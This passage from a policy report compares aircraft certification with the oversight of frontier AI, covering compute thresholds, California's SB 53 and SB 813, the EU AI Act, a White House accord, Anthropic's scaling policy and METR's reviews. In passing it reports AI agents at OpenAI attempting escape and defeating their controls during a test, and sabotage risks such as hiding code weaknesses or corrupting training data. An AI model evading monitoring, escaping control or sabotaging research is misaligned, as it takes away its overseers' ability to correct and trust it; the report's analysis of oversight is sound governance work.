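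The experiment could reveal little about rare faults. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 has a dangerous hidden defect, and each side certifies 200 aircraft. Each side would have an 82% chance of never encountering the defect. If a defective aircraft did turn up, both sets of inspectors might miss the fault, as the FAA did with the Alaska aircraft. The agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors would now spend more time finding problems earlier in production, where someone could have noticed the missing bolts.

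The July decision applied to the final certificate for each aircraft, not to the approval of designs, where the limits in the 2020 Act still apply. The FAA is under pressure to approve designs faster. AVweb's *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* reports that the 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of the MAX, was certified in August 2026 after more than eight years. The US Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, argued that slow approvals could leave the country behind China. In June 2026 the FAA proposed to write some of its most common exemptions and special conditions into its general standards. *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the agency also proposed to bring some requirements closer to Europe's. This could save time without weakening any check, provided the agency only standardises decisions it already makes routinely.

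### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers already do most of what the FAA delegates to Boeing, without any such delegation. Their own staff choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether a new version is different enough to need another review. This makes the MCAS case uncomfortably familiar, because Boeing assessed a limited version of the system, made it more powerful, and let people go on relying on what they knew about the earlier version. The FAA at least had a legal right to the information that Boeing held back.

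AI changes much faster than aircraft. The MAX 7 took more than eight years to certify, while OpenAI made at least six named launches in eight months of 2026. If a regulator took even a year to approve each system, it would often be judging one that the developer had already replaced. Medical software changes at a pace closer to AI's, which is why the FDA wanted to assess companies.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list conditions that help a regulator to approve products one at a time. The regulator must be able to define the product exactly, identify the companies that make it, observe their tests and measure the risks. Drugs meet these conditions well because the molecule stays the same, companies have to register their trials, and specialists have studied for decades how medicines damage the liver. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits badly, partly because the product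 is hard to define, several companies may share in developing and using it, and there is deep uncertainty about the possible harms.

Aircraft engineers have a long list of known ways an aircraft can fail, and agreed limits on how often each may happen. AI developers have no settled equivalent. Google DeepMind called its own thresholds for dangerous stealth somewhat arbitrary, and OpenAI had not written a standard for Critical safeguards when it needed one. Standards do not guarantee safety, as the Boeing 737 MAX met most of the relevant ones. But they gave investigators something definite to check, and the investigators identified the particular assumption that was wrong.

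A less obvious difference is in accident data. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year worldwide, so a failure that happens once in 10 million flights should appear about four times a year. Flight recorders preserve the evidence, and independent investigators have a legal right to it. AI companies have far more conversations to study than airlines have flights, which helps with common misbehaviour. But there are few or no cases of the rare disasters that most concern regulators, and the companies hold most of the records. METR could examine OpenAI's July incident only on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

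It can be easier to correct an AI system than an aircraft. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, while the MAX was grounded for 20 months. This advantage disappears once copies of the weights leave the developer's control. Regulators in different countries could together ground the whole fleet of nearly 400 MAX aircraft because each knew which airlines were flying them, but nobody could shut down every copy of a stolen model this way.

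Approval also gives a regulator influence over a company's future behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a drug company has good reason to be honest because it will soon need approval for its next product. This incentive could be stronger for AI developers, who release new products more often, if a regulator had the power to refuse approval. However, Boeing had needed the FAA's approval for new aircraft for decades and still did not tell the agency how MCAS had changed.

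## What laws and agreements require to be verified

The main laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to assess the risks themselves, publish or file an account of how they manage them, and report serious incidents. These laws are much less demanding than those for aircraft. Boeing cannot deliver an airliner until the FAA, or someone acting for it, has approved both the design and the individual aircraft. Legislators still had to decide which AI developers to cover, and whether the duties should concern a model, a release or the whole company.

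### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, whatever models those developers make. They were partly responding to SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

They think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models in mathematics and coding by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models on the same subjects, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Computing power that a model uses while answering doesn't count as training, so a developer can make a system more capable without getting closer to the bill's threshold.

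It is also hard to agree on which operations count towards the threshold. Suppose a training run crashes after 6 × 10^25 operations, and the developer goes back to a version saved at 4 × 10^25 and finishes the model with another 5 × 10^25. The developer has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but only 9 × 10^25 of them contributed to the finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about computing power used to generate training data, and about models that keep learning after release. Different states might give different answers, and a developer near the threshold would choose the most convenient one.

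Some dangers don't come from any one model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention stolen secrets, sabotage by insiders, and a developer that quietly abolishes an internal body meant to guard against such risks. They also imagine a company using a powerful model to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the company's other software, staff and trading strategy. A system made of hundreds of small models might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them reaches a threshold.

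They do not favour regulating uses either. Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected important decisions, including those about employment. Read literally, the bill might have required an employer to prepare both documents before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. A company that uses an AI system would also struggle to discover that the developer had accidentally trained it to deceive people.

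Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative law applies to developers rather than to individual models or releases. It covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect such a trigger to need fewer revisions than a technical one, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their products. Covered developers might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, and disclose big decisions between reports, so nobody would need to decide whether an update was a "new model".

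The claim that change is slow is more convincing for the list of companies than for what happens inside them. OpenAI remained the same company through six launches in eight months, but it rewrote its safety rules while deciding whether to release GPT-6 Astra. A spring assessment of its governance might have been out of date by September.

A mixed option would impose duties on the whole company once it used 10^26 operations to train one model. The trigger could also be $100 million spent on computing power for that training, and legislators could add a test based on the company's total spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. Less than three months later, California adopted a similar law, SB 53, which combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one based on revenue (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).

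### What a compute threshold does well

The strengths of compute thresholds are mostly practical. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Charlie Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out that developers can measure training compute, regulators can verify it, and both can estimate it before a training run starts. A rule based on test results cannot apply until there is a model to test, and by then an agent in training may already have reached the internet. More training compute also tends to produce more capable models, and the figure is hard to manipulate.

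A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this objection themselves, and they concede that nobody has found a property of models that works better than compute as a trigger.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so the law would not cover models as capable as those it was written for. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a growing number of ordinary models exceed the threshold.

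Californian legislators tried to deal with both problems in SB 1047, but in different versions of the bill. The version of May 2024 also covered any model that was expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have caught efficient models. The final version dropped this and covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, which would have excluded cheap ones.

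A threshold can also reflect a particular risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise, and the European Commission can designate a model below that figure based on its size, test scores, number of users and other criteria. This is more flexible than a single number, but developers near the threshold are less certain whether the law covers them.

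Spending thresholds also go out of date. A company that spends $200 million a year on AI research and doubles its budget annually will pass $1 billion within three years, even if it gets no closer to the frontier. Legislators would have to update Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure too, though probably less often.

### Small companies, open weights and corporate structure

Rules for large developers miss small companies with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and say they have no very good answer. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and worry that strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies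 first. California's legislators knowingly left the same gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Whether a company counts as small also depends on what the law measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover a start-up that had raised $5 billion, spent $2 billion a year on research and had nothing to sell. The same company would escape SB 53's heaviest duties, which apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it is a poor measure of what a research company might build.

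When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer's monitoring, release committee and safety culture no longer affect the copies. Testing the model thoroughly before publication is therefore worth more than inspecting the company afterwards. SB 53 treats publishing the weights as deployment, so the original developer has to make its disclosures by then. But someone who downloads the model and retrains it with a modest amount of compute is probably not a "frontier developer", because the definition depends on how much compute that person has used or intends to use.

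Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model counts as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less compute, so the threshold does little about small changes with serious effects.

A developer might try to stay below a company threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Banking law, for example, has tests for common control, and labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer. There are also so few frontier developers that a sudden reorganisation would be obvious.

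SB 53 adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a developer can't get below the revenue threshold just by splitting itself into several companies. It has no similar rule for compute. If two sister companies each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, the model would be above the compute threshold, but on a literal reading neither company would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might well treat them as one company. The legislature could remove the doubt by requiring affiliates' compute to be added up as well.

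For customers, the most important objection is that rules about a company may not cover the model they want to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't rule out duties concerning models, such as publishing test results or an account of how each model should behave, and they want these to be part of a wider set of duties on the developer. Their proposal allows for model testing, but whether any testing happens depends on what legislators put in the law.

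### The rules compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When the governor signed it, agreed amendments brought it close to SB 53. The EU entry in the table covers both the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply.

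| Law | Trigger | Thing examined | Treatment of changes | Internal use | Frequency | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The developer's safety framework and its risk assessments for frontier models | New disclosures for a new or "substantially modified" model; the developer explains how it applies the term | The framework must cover it, and the state receives summaries of risk assessments | Framework reviewed yearly; internal-use summaries every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Not required; the developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part |
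| California, SB 813 | An auditor applies for state approval | The auditor's competence and independence | None specified for AI systems | None specified | Approved auditors report to the state yearly | Developers may hire an approved auditor but don't have to |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Critical safety incidents reported within 72 hours | Not required |
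| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | The model's risks; the Code adds the developer's governance and security | The Code requires an updated report if a change seriously undermines the earlier reasoning | Unclear for models that never reach the market; the Code's lighter tests start during development | Under the Code, reports on the most capable models updated at least every six months, with exceptions | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the Commission can evaluate a model itself |

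Under both SB 53 and the EU rules, who is covered depends on a model, but the scrutiny extends beyond that model. Both are closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's mixed option than to either pure option.

### What California would learn about Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, earns $2 billion a year. It trained its flagship with 8 × 10^25 operations and later used another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the flagship is a frontier model. Larkfield therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into several updates.

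Larkfield must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law sets no minimum score or maximum level of risk, so Larkfield chooses its own standards. The state can penalise it for breaking them or for making materially false statements about them. If Larkfield changes the framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could relax a rule and release a model under the new version before disclosing the change.

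When Larkfield releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a report by the day of release. The report must include basic information, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part in them. A system card can contain all of this. If Larkfield cancels the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it does not have to publish the report.

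It is less clear whether the drug company's variant needs a new report. It uses the flagship's weights with a looser biology filter, so Larkfield could argue that the model has not changed. Others could argue that the filter is part of the model, because the law defines an AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based system". Larkfield must explain in the framework how it decides when a change is substantial enough for a new report, so it will usually settle the question itself, though the state can challenge its decision.

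Larkfield never releases its coding agent to outsiders, but if the underlying model counts as a frontier model, SB 53 still requires Larkfield's framework to cover the risks of using it internally. These include the risk that the model gets round oversight. Larkfield must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, so customers and researchers cannot check them.

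Even a conscientious developer might send a quarterly summary too late. Less than ten weeks passed between the first escape attempt by OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack, so the whole episode could have happened between two summaries.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

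The Hugging Face attack might fit only the fourth category, and even that is open to dispute. It happened during a test, but one meant to measure hacking, not deception. The agents certainly defeated their controls, but it is much less clear whether they used "deceptive techniques" to do so, or how much this increased the risk of catastrophe.

Enforcement depends largely on the state attorney general finding out about a violation. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law counts as large. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. These employees may be the most likely to notice if Larkfield isn't following its published framework.

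### Approving the auditors

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, addresses the shortage of trusted outside auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first framework of its kind in the country. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

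The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff and is free from control by the companies it examines. A developer may pay for its own assessment at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

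These rules address some of the problems of financial auditing, but auditors will still depend on clients for repeat business, and the agency will not routinely repeat audits to check their work. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and that approval of an auditor is not an endorsement of any AI system. A careless developer can therefore release its model without an audit. The main incentive to have one is its value as evidence in court. If someone sues Larkfield over harm from its model, an audit to an approved standard is relevant, though not conclusive, and could help Larkfield show that it took reasonable precautions.

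### The European Union's general-purpose rules

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it; assess and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; and keep it secure. The Commission can request documents, obtain access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

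The Act is fairly brief about how to do this, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies most of the detail. A signatory writes a safety framework for the company and a report on each model. The model report sets out the risks, the test results and why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable, so it is rather like a safety case. The signatory gives the report to the Commission's AI Office but doesn't have to publish it in full.

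The Code also sets requirements for the organisation. Signatories must make particular people responsible for managing risk and overseeing that work, give them enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. An examiner could therefore ask who approved a release as well as what the model scored.

It treats changes more precisely than California's law does. A signatory must update its report when it has reason to believe that the argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. New tools, further training or more computing power when the model answers could each undermine that argument, even if the model keeps the same name. During development, signatories run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as a set date, amount of training compute or number of people with access. These tests are similar to the checks on early transitions that proved necessary with OpenAI's agents.

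The Code normally requires outside evaluators to test a model before release, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early enough and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the check for unusual new models, for which expertise is hardest to find.

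The rules are least clear about models that a company uses only internally. Most of a provider's duties under the EU AI Act begin when it places a model on the EU market. The Act's introductory text exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but under the same text models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A model that its developer uses only in a Californian laboratory may still fall outside European law.

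Signing the Code is also optional. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act still applies to companies that refuse, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

### Quality management and product documentation together

The Act sets different rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or identify people by their faces. For some of these, an independent body examines both the company and the product, much as aviation regulators do.

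Suppose a company wants to sell airports a system that recognises faces. There are official technical standards for such systems, but the company has followed only some of them. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to use the procedure in Annex VII of the Act:

1. The company applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments.
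2. The notified body examines the company's quality management system. This includes its procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and monitoring after sale, and the responsibilities of its managers and staff.
3. The notified body examines the technical documentation for the face-recognition system. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more tests or run its own. If nothing else is sufficient, it can ask for access to the trained model.
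4. If both parts meet the requirements, the company can put the product on the market. The certificate for a system of this kind lasts up to four years, and the company can apply to renew it.
5. The notified body returns periodically to audit the quality management system, and can test the product again.

The company must tell the notified body if it plans to alter its quality management system, and get approval for product changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. Changes that the company described in advance and the notified body assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA similarly accepts change plans for medical software.

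Examining both the company's procedures and the product documents can catch problems that either examination alone would miss. An examiner who has studied the company's procedures for data is more likely to notice if good accuracy figures came from a badly chosen test set. A well-organised company might still have trained this particular system on too few faces of elderly people, which should be apparent from the product documents. Reviewers in the FDA's pilot also wanted both kinds of evidence.

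The procedure will cover fewer systems than its position in the Act might suggest. Providers of face-recognition and other biometric systems can assess their own systems if they fully follow the official standards. Most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including those for hiring, education and credit, need only the provider's own assessment. The provider has to check its quality management and documentation, but no outsider has to confirm the results beforehand. Products such as medical devices mostly go through the procedures in their own sector's laws.

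The same procedure would also be difficult to apply to a general chat assistant, which has no single purpose to test against and changes too often for a four-year certificate.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The wording in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* commits each company to four layers of control:

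1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
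4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The Accord is mainly about the organisation. Its first layer covers training, so it applies to events like the Hugging Face attack, which began long before any release. But the auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If Larkfield's policy is to read one abuse alert in a hundred, an auditor could confirm that staff follow it. Judging whether one in a hundred is enough would require a standard from outside the company.

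The agreement has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, as the National Law Review explains. It also does not specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test the controls, what the board committee must do about a serious finding, or whether anyone outside the company will see the reports. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Ordinary law still applies to what companies tell the public, so a developer that falsely advertised a clean audit could face action for deceiving its customers.

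Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. The question is still a good one, because six companies could choose six auditors who each have a different idea of an adequate control.

The administration has since added dates. Its AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, met the companies on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carrying a Reuters report, gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

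| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance; the companies "will aim" to do this |

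Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the agreement as nonbinding. But the deadlines make it easier to check whether the companies have done what they promised, such as hiring an auditor by December 31. Meeting a deadline shows little about the quality of the audit, because a company could meet the first one by signing a contract before the auditor had examined anything.

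The order of the steps is also awkward, because the companies have 28 days to choose auditors but the minimum standards for the controls are not due until a month after that. An auditor hired on 31 December would have at most 31 days before the board committee met. Even the lightest audits Brundage and colleagues describe can take longer, so the first committee meetings will probably deal more with plans for an audit than with its results.

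The Accord says it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. Congress would then have to add most of the missing details, starting with a definition of the companies covered, since the Accord currently applies to those that signed it. An executive order issued the same day called for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, according to Business Standard, and legislators could use that definition to decide when the law applies. They would also need rules on who may act as an auditor. California's rules on this are not due until January 2028, a year after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

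## Combining the three kinds of check

An auditor working under the White House Accord would examine a company's controls, while testers examine its models and reviewers examine its releases. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system has to consider all three results together, because each affects how useful the others are.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a safety test catches 80% of unsafe releases and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Before testing, 1% of a careful developer's releases are unsafe, compared with 10% of a careless developer's. The careless developer may also run the test badly, for example by giving up too soon on difficult prompts, so that it catches only 40% of unsafe releases. All these numbers are invented. For every 1,000 releases, they give the following results:

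| | Careful developer | Careless developer, good tests | Careless developer, poor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe releases that pass | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| Safe releases that pass | 891 | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a release that passed is unsafe | 0.2% | 2.4% | 6.9% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

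P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(pass)

For the careful developer, this is (0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.2%. A pass from the careless developer with poor tests leaves about 30 times as much risk. A hospital that saw only the test results could not tell the two developers apart. An audit of each organisation would help by providing evidence about how often it produces unsafe releases and how well it runs its tests.

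A release check helps establish whether the test result applies to the release. Suppose the careless developer tests well but alters a fifth of its releases between test and launch, so the result does not apply to them. If 10% of the altered releases are unsafe, the overall risk rises from 2.4% to 3.9% (0.8 × 2.4% + 0.2 × 10%). Configuration drift after launch can have the same effect.

A good audit of a developer is not enough to clear a release that nobody has tested. The careful developer might argue that it doesn't need to test, because even its untested releases carry a risk of only 1%, which is lower than the risk from the careless developer's tested ones. But ten of its 1,000 releases are unsafe, and an audit of the organisation cannot identify which ten. The test would catch eight of them. The 1% is also an average, and a model with a new ability could be much riskier than earlier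 releases.

Failed tests are harder to interpret at a careful company. The careful developer's test fails 107 of every 1,000 releases, and 99 of those are safe. When more than nine in ten failures are false alarms, staff may start to dismiss failures, so an auditor should find out what happens after a test fails.

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for severe harm from frontier AI. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which facts a decision depends on.

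### Results that lapse

The schedule that Brundage and colleagues propose combines periodic audits, reviews of major changes and continuous monitoring, and a finding lapses automatically when an important assumption behind it fails. At Larkfield, the invented developer, the schedule might look like this:

| When | What examiners check | What makes a result lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Who can stop a release, how staff handle alerts, and whether safety staff have enough time and authority | A merger, a major reorganisation or a serious incident |
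| When Larkfield starts a major training run, releases a model, or gives one new tools or users | The changed system, its safeguards and the reasons for going ahead | A further change to the system, or a new attack that the tests did not include |
| Continuously | Hashes of the weights, system prompts, filter thresholds, the agent's permissions and the number of unread alerts | A gap in the logs, or a monitor that stops working |

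Suppose an engineer gives Larkfield's coding agent the password to a customer database. The monitoring system compares the agent's permissions with those on record and raises an alert. The agent's last test result lapses, because the testers assumed that it could not reach customer data. Larkfield can either withdraw the password, check that the agent has not already used it and restore the old result, or ask for a review of the agent with its new access.

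The alert might also cast doubt on the annual audit. If the auditors reported that two people must approve every new permission, and the engineer acted alone, that finding was either wrong or out of date. The auditors would then need to check other permissions, since there may be more exceptions.

One event can affect several results at once. If someone publishes a new jailbreak that works on the flagship, the results for the bank's variant, the drug company's variant and the manufacturer's copy become doubtful, because all three share most of the flagship's training. Larkfield can add a filter on its own servers within hours, but has to ask the manufacturer to update the copy in the manufacturer's data centre.

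Larkfield needs to decide in advance what to do when a result lapses. A lapsed result does not show that a system is dangerous, and shutting down a service that people depend on may do more harm than leaving it running. Larkfield might turn off the new tool at once, allow the rest of the service to run for seven days, and require a named executive to approve any extension. Without a deadline, the company could let its results lapse and carry on as before.

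The conditions also have to be few enough for people to take them seriously. Suppose Larkfield records 40 conditions for each of its five systems, and each condition has a 1% chance of failing in any week. Larkfield would then average two lapses a week. If most were harmless, staff would have as much reason to ignore them as to ignore false alarms from a test.

### Anthropic's earlier rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how hard it is to choose a schedule. From October 2024, the company had to reassess its models comprehensively when effective compute had increased fourfold or when six months of improvements made after initial training had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency would give a fourfold increase.

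The interval had previously been three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of more thorough ones. The company's public record of the policy, Anthropic (2026), lists several shortfalls from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping its best answer. Anthropic thought all the shortfalls posed minimal risk. The delay probably mattered less than the weak elicitation, which can make a test miss more dangerous models.

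Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also tied the assessments to a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

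Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in some circumstances, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, no competitor is close, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, which researches AI governance, was more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow in practice. It also welcomed the new Risk Reports, but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Both views can be right, because the new policy requires Anthropic to explain much more about its risks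 but leaves it freer to go ahead despite them.

### What prompts a Risk Report

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. A report covers every publicly deployed model, and any model in internal use that Anthropic has found to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. It describes the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk.

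Some events require a separate analysis between reports. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The 30 days run from that determination, not from when staff start using the model, so a slow decision would delay the analysis.

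A Risk Report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If Anthropic releases a model the day after one report's coverage date, almost seven months could pass before a Risk Report includes it. The model's system card would normally fill part of this gap, but it doesn't have to assess risk across the company.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also discuss decisions to use powerful models internally and significant changes to its safeguards since the last report. If it stops using a safeguard it described, it generally reports this in the next Risk Report, and the earlier conclusion does not lapse automatically.

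A commentary on the August 2026 report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content. The gap worsened its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Eleven months is almost twice the longest interval the policy allows between Risk Reports. An automated system that regularly sent dangerous test requests through every part of the service might have found the gap much sooner.

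Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval to each report. They then share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI makes the risk unavoidable.

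The policy requires outside review only if a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and also has significant redactions. The Trust can request a review at other times. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not request one for the August report, and writes that he would at minimum request one next time. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check could show that a Risk Report came out on time, but not that its conclusions were right.

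### METR's reviews

METR has published three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, covered one section of the first Risk Report under version 3.

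In all three, METR judged Anthropic's argument instead of building its own. For the sabotage reports, it examined several ways a model might make a later catastrophe possible, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. METR graded each main claim on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. It could see the passages that Anthropic removed from the public versions, and thought that publishing the five removed from the Opus 4.6 sabotage report would not have significantly improved public understanding of the risk.

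In the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had put no direct pressure on what the model wrote in its step-by-step reasoning, since such pressure can make a model harder to monitor. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who read only the finished report would probably have missed this.

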